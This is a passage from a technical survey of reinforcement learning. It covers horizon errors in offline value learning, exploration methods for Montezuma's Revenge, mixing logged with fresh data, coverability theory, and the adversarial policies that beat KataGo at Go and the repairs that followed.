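They argue that a long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn, even when the values are perfect, because the best next movement depends on a distant goal in complicated ways. A hierarchical policy splits this decision between two networks. One picks a subgoal $n$ steps ahead, and the other picks the movements that lead to it.

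The paper's own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. A generative network trained on the data proposes 32 subgoals, a value function picks the best, and a second network imitates the recorded actions that led to such subgoals. The value function learns from $n$-step targets and estimates the return from continuing as the data did, so its targets involve no maximum and no unrecorded actions. Double SHARSA also uses values to choose the individual movements. The table gives average success rates in percent after training on 100 million transitions. HIQL is an earlier method that combines one-step value learning with a hierarchical policy.

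| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | 0 | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| CRL | 0 | 15 | 2 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| SAC+BC, multi-step | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| Hierarchical imitation | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 22 | 94 | 72 | 68 |

Multi-step returns, with the same network, helped SAC+BC a great deal on the 20-button puzzle and in the maze. They did not help on the cubes, where only hierarchical policies scored above zero. Hierarchical imitation reached 26 percent on the cubes without learning any values, so much of the difficulty there must lie in the policy.

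SHARSA's success on the puzzles is a little surprising, because it improves on the behaviour policy's values only once. On the D4RL mazes, a method that also improved only once scored far below IQL. Yet when Park and colleagues used IQL's value learning in SHARSA, it performed no better than SHARSA's own simpler rule.

None of the methods mastered all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. SHARSA's score on the 24-button puzzle rose to 71 percent, but its score on the cubes fell from 36 to 21 percent. Nearly all of that 21 percent came from one of the five goals, which the agent reached 99 percent of the time.

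### The bias of a longer return

A multi-step target contains rewards that followed the behaviour policy's actions. As Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, point out, a good action can therefore get a low target because the actions recorded after it were poor. Xu and colleagues combine the two sources of error in an approximate formula for the squared value error at the start of an episode:

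$$\frac{H}{n}\,L + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2.$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared TD error for $n$-step targets, and $\bar{A}$ is the average loss from taking a recorded action instead of following the target policy. The first term is based on the assumption that errors are random and partly cancel. The losses in the second term all have the same sign, so they don't cancel. The typical errors for a task of 1,000 steps with $L = 0.01$ at every $n$ are as follows.

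| Average loss per recorded action | $n = 1$ | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Longer returns help in the top row but hurt in the bottom one. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SHARSA and other multi-step methods assume the behaviour in the data is nearly optimal over short stretches.

Xu and colleagues tested this by adding occasional wrong actions to the combination-lock data. A wrong action 1,000 states into the chain wastes about 1,000 steps, and every 64-step target that spans it includes the whole loss. The 64-step learner failed with any amount of corruption, even when 88 percent of the runs contained no wrong actions. The wrong actions did not affect the one-step learner, but even on clean data its error grew about a thousandfold as the chain lengthened from 512 to 4,096 states.

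### Horizon methods from 2026

Action chunking avoids this bias by treating several consecutive actions as one decision. The value function scores the whole chunk, so the rewards recorded during the chunk are the correct ones for its target. But the agent cannot react in the middle of a chunk, and it has many more possible chunks than single actions to choose from.

*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (Jawaid, 2026) combines action chunks of $k$ steps with subgoals $c$ steps apart. A task of $T$ steps needs $T/c$ backups between subgoals and $c/k$ backups to reach each one. If every backup adds the same error, the total error is smallest at $c = \sqrt{Tk}$. For 4,000 steps and chunks of 5, the error is at most that of about 57 backups, compared with 126 for a hierarchy without chunks and 4,000 for one-step learning. Jawaid offers this as intuition, not a guarantee for the trained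 system. The count also leaves out the bias from the recorded actions between subgoals.

The method, HiQC, averaged 53 percent on nine tasks from OGBench, the benchmark Park and colleagues based their tasks on, compared with 42 percent for HIQL. Most of the improvement was in navigation. In the giant humanoid maze, HiQC scored 33 percent and HIQL scored 10 percent. But on the 24-button puzzle, HiQC scored only 1 percent, while another chunking method scored 16 percent.

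Abraham and colleagues keep one-step targets and add one-sided penalties. If the recorded rewards plus a later estimate exceed the current estimate, one penalty raises the current estimate, because optimal play must do at least as well as the recorded actions. If the recorded actions were poor, that sum is low and the penalty has no effect. A related penalty lowers later estimates that are too high to be consistent with earlier ones. Both penalties rely on inequalities that hold only on average, so a lucky outcome can distort the estimates when transitions are random.

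Horizon-scalable Q-learning (HQL), Xu and colleagues' method, extends the target through a recorded action only if the value function assigns that action a value at least as high as the best of a few alternatives sampled from a model of the behaviour policy. Otherwise, the target stops there and bootstraps. On the corrupted combination lock, HQL had a lower error than both the one-step and 64-step learners at every chain length.

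On six OGBench settings, HQL averaged 74 percent, compared with 62 percent for Abraham and colleagues' method and 49 percent for the best ordinary TD baseline, which used 8-step targets. The agents reached these scores after a million training steps on fixed data and another million during which they also collected their own. Before that second phase, HQL averaged 40 percent and Abraham and colleagues' method 34 percent. In one maze, HQL rose from 1 percent to 87 percent after it began collecting its own data. Much of HQL's final performance therefore depends on data it collected itself.

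Xu and colleagues also tested a version with chunks on OCBench, a robot manipulation benchmark that Park and Levine (2026) designed in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* to reproduce key properties of human demonstrations. The chunked version averaged 82 percent on eight tasks, compared with 53 for 100-step returns and 46 for 200-step returns. These scores also reflect a phase of self-collected data, and each task was run once.

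It is not entirely clear why HQL works so well. About 77 percent of its targets covered one step, 17 percent covered two, and none covered more than six. By the square-root rule, the average of roughly 1.3 steps would reduce random errors by only about 12 percent compared with one-step learning, so a shorter chain of backups is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues credit the choice of which targets to extend, which relies on the value function's own ranking of actions. That ranking can be wrong.

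### Separating horizon errors from missing data

In the combination lock, the one-step learner trained on every state-action pair, so its errors cannot come from gaps in the data.

The robot tasks are harder to interpret because the coverage check used fewer objects. A puzzle with 16 buttons has 65,536 settings and about a million combinations of setting and button press. A puzzle with 24 buttons has about 400 million combinations. A billion transitions contain only about 10 million presses, so they cover at most 2.5 percent of the 24-button combinations, and any method has to generalise to the rest. SHARSA still solved most of the 24-button test from the same data, so the data was sufficient for at least one method.

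The gain from multi-step returns doesn't prove that the horizon is the problem either, because these returns also leave fewer chances for extrapolation errors. SAC+BC's one-step targets use the policy's own next action, which may not be in the data. With 25-step returns, there are 25 times fewer such estimates between the start and the goal. IQL's targets never use unrecorded actions, yet it reached only one of the five goals on the 20-button puzzle. This suggests that the horizon is the problem there, though IQL's policy can still exploit wrong values for unrecorded actions. For the eight cubes, where no method did well, insufficient coverage remains a possible cause.

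When the true values are known, the pattern of errors can help distinguish the causes. If the learned values are stored in a table, an error from a gap shrinks with distance from the gap, whereas accumulated errors are small near the end of an episode and grow toward the start, even when every state-action pair is in the data. The TD error on recorded transitions can be small in both cases, so someone who has only the dataset cannot use it to tell which problem they have.

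## Montezuma's Revenge: exploration and mixed data as remedies

Pessimism, constraints and longer backups change how a learner uses its data, but only new data can give it information about states the existing data never reach. The standard test of methods for collecting such data is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player searches a temple full of traps for keys and treasure. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the first room's key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of that room once every few million.

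### Why early play leaves the later rooms unknown

Before the agent finds the key, every reward in its data is zero. A value function that is zero everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation on every recorded transition, so its TD error is zero and training doesn't change it. A neural network extrapolates these zeros to the later rooms.

The agent therefore underrates the later rooms and, as with the underrated action in the bandit example, has no reason to look for them. Occasional random actions rarely get it there. Suppose the agent leaves a room by luck in one episode out of 10,000, and every room is equally hard. It would then get through two rooms in only one episode out of 100 million. An agent that had learned to leave the first room reliably would need only about 10,000 more episodes to get through the second, but it can learn this only if it receives a reward along the way.

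Discounting weakens the signal further. A reward 300 steps away keeps 5 percent of its size at a discount factor of 0.99 and 74 percent at 0.999, and Burda and colleagues got much better scores with the higher value. Their baseline, a standard policy-learning algorithm called PPO with no exploration method, averaged 2,497 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human. The game is still hard for many agents. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists scores between 0 and 2,890 for six agents.

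### Paying the agent for novelty

Adding a novelty bonus to the game's reward can send the agent somewhere new. In a small environment, the bonus can be $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state visited $n$ times, so a state seen 10,000 times earns a bonus of 0.01 and a state seen four times earns 0.5. The bonus counts toward the value function like any other reward, and bootstrapping carries it back from the edge of the explored region to the start. Pessimism instead subtracts value where there is little data.

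Counting fails on screen images because almost every image occurs only once. Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, estimates novelty with two networks. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change. The second, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus for a screen $x$ is the remaining error,

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2,$$

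which is small for familiar screens and larger for unfamiliar ones.

The agent learns separate values for game rewards and exploration bonuses and adds them. The bonus values include bonuses from later episodes, since the agent can still find new rooms in the next game. The game-reward values include only rewards from the current episode. If they included later ones, the agent could learn to collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

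RND averaged 8,152 points. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even agents that received only bonuses and no game rewards consistently found more than half the rooms.

A similar bonus, based on the error in predicting the next screen, averaged only 400 points. That agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. In this version of the game, the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, so an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether its next step will cross over. The prediction error never goes away, so the agent keeps getting a bonus there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that can't stop watching static. RND largely avoids it because the output it has to predict for each screen is fixed.

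RND has trouble with plans that span many rooms. The first level has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so to reach it the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small, and the agent saved them only rarely and by accident.

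Researchers have since tried to design bonuses that need less play. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases its bonus on learning progress and reports meaningful scores on the game within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million.

### Returning before exploring

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) attribute the failures of earlier exploration methods to two weaknesses. An algorithm may lose track of a promising area before it has finished exploring there (detachment), or its own exploratory actions may stop it from getting back to a distant state (derailment). For example, an agent that takes a random action 1 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of completing a 300-step route without a random action.

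Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it, usually by restoring a saved state of the game emulator.
3. Take 100 random actions, each with a 95 percent chance of repeating the one before.
4. Add any new states to the archive, and replace old routes with better ones.

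To keep the archive manageable, the method shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one cell. The search doesn't learn a value function, so it avoids value errors. It yields action sequences that would fail as soon as the emulator repeated an action, so a second phase trains a policy on the randomized game. Training starts near the end of a successful run, where reward is close, and the starting point moves earlier as the policy improves. This backward order matches the leaves-first updates on the seven-state tree.

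Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points this way. It did far better when the cells recorded the room, the agent's position, the level and the keys it held. The search also favored the state with the most keys at each position, which encouraged the agent to save keys, a behavior RND had failed to learn. In another variant, a trained policy returns the agent to the chosen state without restoring the emulator.

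| Agent | Extra help | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 2,497 |
| Average human | | 4,753 |
| RND | Novelty bonus | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | Resets | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with a return policy | Knowledge of rooms and keys | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore | Resets and knowledge of rooms and keys | 1,731,645 |

The last score is above the human record of 1.2 million, and a time limit of 400,000 frames kept it from going higher. The table also shows how much the result depends on what the designers supplied. Some current work still relies on such help. *TopoExplore* (2026), for example, reads the room, position and keys from the game's memory.

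### Exploration in 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, keep the resets but don't use cells. Their search runs a group of game copies, 32 in some experiments, each taking random actions for a few steps at a time. It then picks the surviving copy with the most reward, breaking ties by RND's measure of novelty. Copies that died restart from the chosen copy's state. If every copy dies, they go back to an earlier state and try again, which helps when the group has reached a position where death is unavoidable.

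This search needed about a tenth of the interaction that standard novelty-bonus methods need. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training a policy to maximize a novelty bonus is wasteful because the bonus keeps changing. Policies trained on the runs the search found far outscored other methods without game-specific knowledge on Montezuma's Revenge and two other hard games. The same approach solved simulated robot-hand and maze tasks from camera images, with rewards only for success and no demonstrations.

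An agent that can't reset can still explore with longer actions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills called options, such as crossing a room, and can choose one as a single decision. It first learns features of the screen that change slowly during play. These tend to distinguish regions with few connections between them, such as separate rooms. For each feature, Wayfarer trains one option to raise that feature's value and another to lower it. The main value function learns from the game's rewards which action or option to choose. The agent seems to use options mostly where it has little experience and ordinary actions where it has more.

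Wayfarer has the best results on ten difficult Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play, with some of its largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge. Single-stream agents can't run hundreds of games in parallel, as RND does, so their scores better indicate how well an agent would learn on one physical machine.

### Mixing logged and fresh data

An agent may need to explore less if someone has already found the rewards. In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) give the agent a log of earlier play and also let it act. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, is fitted Q-iteration, except that in each round the current greedy policy collects new transitions, and the regression then uses both the log and all the transitions collected so far.

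The earlier inequality for a greedy policy's loss shows why both logged and fresh data matter. A log that covers a good policy limits the loss from underestimates, while fresh data limit the loss from overestimates, which would otherwise require pessimism. If the estimate has small Bellman error on both, the learned policy performs about as well as any policy the log covers, or better. If the error is large along the learned policy's own path, the fresh data reveal it and the next regression corrects it.

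Song and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From state A, one action leads to B and the other to C. Every action at B gives a reward of 1. At C, one action gives 1 and the other 0, but the log covers only A and B, so the better action at C is unknown. Both routes from A look equally good, and an offline learner may go to C and choose the wrong action. Hy-Q may do the same, but it then receives a reward of 0 where it predicted 1 and discards that value function. If it goes to B instead, it receives 1 despite the gap in the data.

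Hy-Q's guarantee requires Bellman completeness, a log that covers a good policy, and a limit on how many times new policies can reveal unfamiliar kinds of Bellman error. The log must also make up a substantial share of the training data. If 100,000 logged transitions were pooled with 10 million fresh ones, they would be about 1 percent of the data, and the learner could forget what they contain. Hy-Q therefore uses a fixed number of logged samples in every update.

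For Montezuma's Revenge, Song and colleagues used logs from an RND agent that scored about 6,400, in some cases mixed with random play. With 100,000 logged transitions, Hy-Q needed less than a tenth of RND's fresh data, though this doesn't count the exploration RND had to do first to produce the log. Conservative Q-learning failed on every log, even with a million transitions. Imitation did reasonably well when at least 80 percent of the log came from the RND agent, but when half of it was random play, only Hy-Q did well.

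### Equal sampling from old and new data

The same idea works on robots with a few additions. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, which takes half of every training batch from the old data and half from the agent's own. The passive Atari agents also caught up with the active ones once half of their training data was their own. RLPD has no separate offline training phase and no penalty for departing from the old data.

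Adding only equal sampling to an ordinary algorithm could make its values diverge. RLPD prevents this with LayerNorm, which does not discourage the agent from trying actions outside the data as a pessimistic penalty would. RLPD also trains ten value networks and makes several updates per environment step.

On a set of 21 tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method in each task group. It scored 2.5 times the previous best on a robot-hand task of opening a door, and it was the first method to solve all six D4RL mazes, in less than a third of the usual number of steps. Ball and colleagues also tested it with the robot-hand data reduced to 22 human demonstrations. RLPD still beat earlier methods that had the full data, but without LayerNorm it made no progress on any task.

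The exact mixture mattered less than having both old and new data. Using one quarter old data worked slightly better on one walking task, but learning was slower and less consistent where rewards were rare. When the old data was used only to fill the replay buffer at the start, a large set of mediocre runs held the agent back. Pessimism, in the form of taking the lower of two value estimates, also made RLPD worse on a large maze.

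RLPD became a common starting point. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for learning on real robots, uses it as the core algorithm. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticizes RLPD for picking transitions at random within each half, regardless of their usefulness, and proposes choosing them actively. Other methods train offline first. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a transitional phase, which takes up the first 25,000 of 300,000 environment steps in its RLPD experiments. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) attributes the difficulty of fine-tuning to forgetting, and adds an imitation term in its Montezuma's Revenge experiments to preserve old skills. Online training can improve results substantially, as it did for horizon-scalable Q-learning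 on long tasks.

### Coverability

Whether exploration can succeed in reasonable time depends on the environment. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the coverability coefficient, the best concentrability coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve for all candidate policies at once:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

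Here $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches the pair $(s,a)$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h$ is the data distribution for that step. An equivalent definition that is easier to compute is the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair, summed over all pairs, at the step where this sum is largest.

Suppose there are only two policies and, ignoring actions, two rooms. At some step, the first policy is in room X with probability 0.9 and room Y with probability 0.1, while the second is in X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. Adding the larger probability for each room gives $0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3$. Data with 69 percent of records from X and 31 percent from Y achieve this coefficient, and no other mixture does better. If the policies never overlapped, the sum would be 2. In the earlier tree with 20 levels, it is about a million.

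If each screen reveals the underlying situation, the coefficient is at most the number of situations times the number of actions, no matter how many images are possible. A game with 24 rooms, 100 positions in each room, and six doors that can each be open or shut has 153,600 situations, which is still a lot but far fewer than the number of possible screens.

Xie and colleagues prove that a small coefficient makes online learning efficient under Bellman completeness, even though the learner never gets data from the ideal distribution. Their proof uses an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every value function that fits all the data so far, picks the one that predicts the highest return from the initial state, and acts on it for an episode. With high probability, the true $Q^*$ remains among the candidates, so the prediction is never below the best achievable return. If the agent's return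 is lower than predicted, the chosen function must have Bellman error along the agent's path. Because that function fits the earlier data, the error must be at state-action pairs the data covered poorly.

Such surprises run out. In the proof, a pair counts as new until the agent's accumulated chance of visiting it reaches $C_{\text{cov}}$ times its share of the ideal distribution. Those shares add up to one, so the total time at new pairs is at most $2C_{\text{cov}}$ visits per step of the episode. After that, the old data say enough about each pair to limit the error there. Ignoring logarithms of the horizon and the number of episodes, the average loss over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps is of the order of

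$$H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\mathcal{F}|}{T}},$$

for total rewards between 0 and 1. Four times the coefficient therefore takes four times as many episodes. The ideal distribution appears only in the proof.

Requiring only that some distribution cover the best policy would be too weak a condition here. The best policy's own distribution always covers it, so meeting this condition doesn't indicate how hard that policy is to find.

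### Coverage as a training objective

GOLF has to search over all value functions that fit the data, which is impractical for neural networks. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, turn coverage into something ordinary algorithms can optimize. Their objective, L1-Coverage, scores a mixture of policies $p$ by

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^p(s,a) + \varepsilon\, d^\pi(s,a)}\right]$$

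at each step, and lower is better. A low score means that no policy spends much of its time where the mixture rarely goes. Because this is an average, places that a policy almost never reaches count for little, and $\varepsilon$ caps each ratio at $1/\varepsilon$.

If a distribution $\mu$ with a finite concentrability coefficient $C$ is known, the learner can build the mixture one policy at a time. Each new policy maximizes the reward

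$$\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_i d^{\pi_i}(s,a) + C\mu(s,a)},$$

where the sum is over the earlier policies. With two rooms, $\mu$ equal to one half for each and $C = 2$, suppose nine policies have all gone to room X. Room X then pays 0.05 and room Y pays 0.5, so the tenth policy goes to Y. This works like a novelty bonus, but it comes with a proof that the finished mixture covers every policy well. Offline algorithms can then use its data for any reward function.

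These rewards require a model of the environment. When the environment is unknown, the algorithm fits a model to its data, computes policies that cover the model, runs them, and refits the model with the new data. Amortila and colleagues prove that this takes a polynomial number of episodes, but the bound grows with the eighth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 256. The result is useful mainly as a proof that such exploration can be efficient.

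Resets can also replace part of the completeness assumption. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi and Foster (2024) prove that low coverability and realizability of $Q^*$ are enough if the learner can return to any state it has already seen. Resets let the learner try the same action from the same state many times and average the targets. It can then estimate the Bellman update there without a function class that contains every update.

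### The price of new data

Most of the RND runs used 1.97 billion frames, about 380 days of play at normal speed. Emulators can shorten that time by running many games at once, but a laboratory with only one robot cannot collect data in parallel.

Seeking novelty can also lead an agent into danger. After collecting the rewards it knew how to get, the RND agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments still look new to the agent because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in its data. In a game the danger is losing a life, but on a real machine such behavior could cause damage or injury.

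Much of what is new to an agent is irrelevant to its task. A timer or passing traffic changes the screen whatever the agent does, and a skill trained to follow such changes would be useless. Wayfarer is meant to avoid this by learning its features from information that helps predict the agent's actions. This removes distractions the agent can't control, but the agent can still be distracted by things it controls that never lead to reward.

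Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that resets are easy in an emulator and often impractical on physical systems. They use resets only during training, so the finished policy runs without them. But training still requires a simulator, and the policy is trained only on states the simulator can produce.

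## Go programs that misjudge positions missing from self-play

A Go program can easily generate new data by playing millions of games against itself. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, learned this way and plays far better than any human. But its games against itself rarely produce certain positions, and its estimates for those positions were so wrong that it lost to an opponent that human amateurs can beat.

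In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### Learning from results, choosing by search

KataGo's network takes a board position and produces two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained the value output to predict the final result of each self-play game. This is Monte Carlo estimation, in which the label is an actual result and not another estimate. Each game has only one result, though. The main training run in 2019 produced about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, so each result labeled about 57 positions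 on average.

KataGo bootstraps a little. Since 2020, according to its documentation, the network has also learned to predict averages of its own later search values, over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns. These predictions are extra outputs, and the main value output still learns from final game results.

Estimates depend on one another much more when KataGo chooses a move. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each visit follows a path down the tree to a new position, asks the network for that position's value, and updates the averages along the path. For a position $n$ with possible next positions $c$, the search value is

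$$U(n) = \frac{v(n) + \sum_c N(c)\,U(c)}{1 + \sum_c N(c)},$$

where $v(n)$ is the network's own estimate and $N(c)$ is the number of visits to $c$. Moves with high averages and high policy probabilities get more visits.

Suppose the network values the current position at 0.6, and the search has made 79 visits to move X, averaging 0.9, and 20 to move Y, averaging 0.5. The position's search value is then about 0.82, and KataGo plays X. If the network misjudges the positions that follow X, both the value and the choice may be wrong. The search does not discount values from later positions, so an error many moves deep can affect the current decision at nearly full size.

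More search visits help if the errors are random and average out, or if the search goes deep enough to reach the outcome. They help much less if the network makes the same error at every position along the way. Suppose a group is doomed, but the network gives its owner a 99 percent chance of winning right up to the capture. If a tenth of the visits get past the capture and return 0, the average is still 0.89. Once the search finds the capture, it sends more visits there, but a policy output that gives the capturing moves low probability can delay this.

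Search errors can also affect the training data, because the policy output learns to match the visit counts. KataGo's documentation describes how a search that consistently undervalues a tactic can fill the data with games that avoid it, until the policy almost never suggests it. The same loop kept the bandit agent from trying its underrated action. To counter it, Wu mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each full search and forces some visits to the moves the noise boosts. This can uncover a single overlooked move, but it is less likely to uncover a large ring of stones, which takes many moves to form.

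### An opponent trained to find the errors

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own turns. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required querying the network but not seeing its weights. The adversary first played an early version of KataGo without search, then played later versions with more search as its win rate rose.

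The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new adversary with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then captured that group.

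The new adversary also beat KataGo without the ban on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search reduces the problem, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for most users.

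For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. It often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

The same adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should win almost none of these games. Its search also assumed that its opponent was KataGo, so it kept mispredicting the other programs' replies.

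Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the study, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way.

### Adding the missing positions

To fix this, Wu started some self-play games from circular positions. KataGo plays these games out, and their results supply the missing labels. An earlier KataGo release, *Experimental Neural Nets*, already included networks trained partly on games that began from human and other external positions.

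From December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games began with the circular attack already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

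Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. For the first defence, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

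| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
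| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Against the December 2023 network, the ring attack's win rate fell to 27 percent at 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The separately trained adversary in the table hardly ever won once the nine-round program searched more deeply. But most of the successful attacks needed only a fraction of the computing power that had gone into the program they beat, 6 percent in the case of the gift attack.

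In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and plans to capture one back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and the adversary can save a group that had looked dead. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions hardly depend on which superko rule applies, even though the rule is one of its inputs. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless. The data therefore contained the shape and the rule, but too few cases where the two together changed the result.

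In a more recent interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu estimates that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for anyone to add every combination by hand.

### Missing data or a network that can't count

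The ring failures have two possible explanations. Self-play may produce too few rings for the network to learn about them, or the network may be unable to compute what matters about a ring, no matter how many it sees.

Wu proposed a mechanism in comments on the online essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from each stone to the next, adding the liberties next to each stone along the way. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring the count can go round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with three liberties might appear to have six or nine. The network would then rate the group as safe when it is close to capture.

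Two observations fit this account. KataGo no longer misjudges the position when someone edits it to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues also found that breaking a ring changed the activity of a few channels in one layer of the network, and that training on circular positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

Wu's mechanism involves both explanations. Wu estimated that large rings are in danger in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so a simple count that fails on them barely raises the training loss. A network could therefore be capable of a better method and never learn it. Wu put the chance that this is broadly right at more than 70 percent.

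The repairs help to separate the explanations. Within two months of the first added positions, KataGo's predictions for many rings had changed dramatically with no change of architecture, so the network can judge at least those rings correctly. Another commenter suggested a stricter version of the second explanation, which predicts that a network unable to recognize rings would learn that they are dangerous in one corner, forget this while learning about another corner, and repeat this cycle forever. In the nine-round experiment, however, the final program still beat all the earlier adversaries in the series when it used enough search, though its training data still included games against them.

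The vision transformer's losses are evidence against blaming convolution. It learned only from its own games and also lost to rings, including in 2.5 percent of its games at 512 visits against the original adversary, which had never played it before. Wang's group had also tried convolutions that cover a wider area, which didn't help. But they note in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that this test used old KataGo games as training data. Those games would contain few rings whichever network was trained on them, so the result is weak evidence about architecture.

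Another weakness is more direct evidence of missing data. Earlier Go programs misplayed a complicated opening called the flying dagger, and KataGo's developers fixed this by training on hand-made positions. The vision transformer was trained without those positions, and *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the weakness appears to have returned.

Missing data alone doesn't explain why each repair carried over so poorly to the next kind of ring. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle once they understand the idea, whereas the network seems to need examples of each, and its architecture may affect how many. Tseng and colleagues cite a network combining convolution and transformer layers that did better on a set of circular positions but still failed on some. In 2026 the KataGo project released transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* credits with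 stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Strength in ordinary fights is only weak evidence that a network handles rings well, since KataGo was superhuman before anyone found the attack.

### Coverage when the labels are final results

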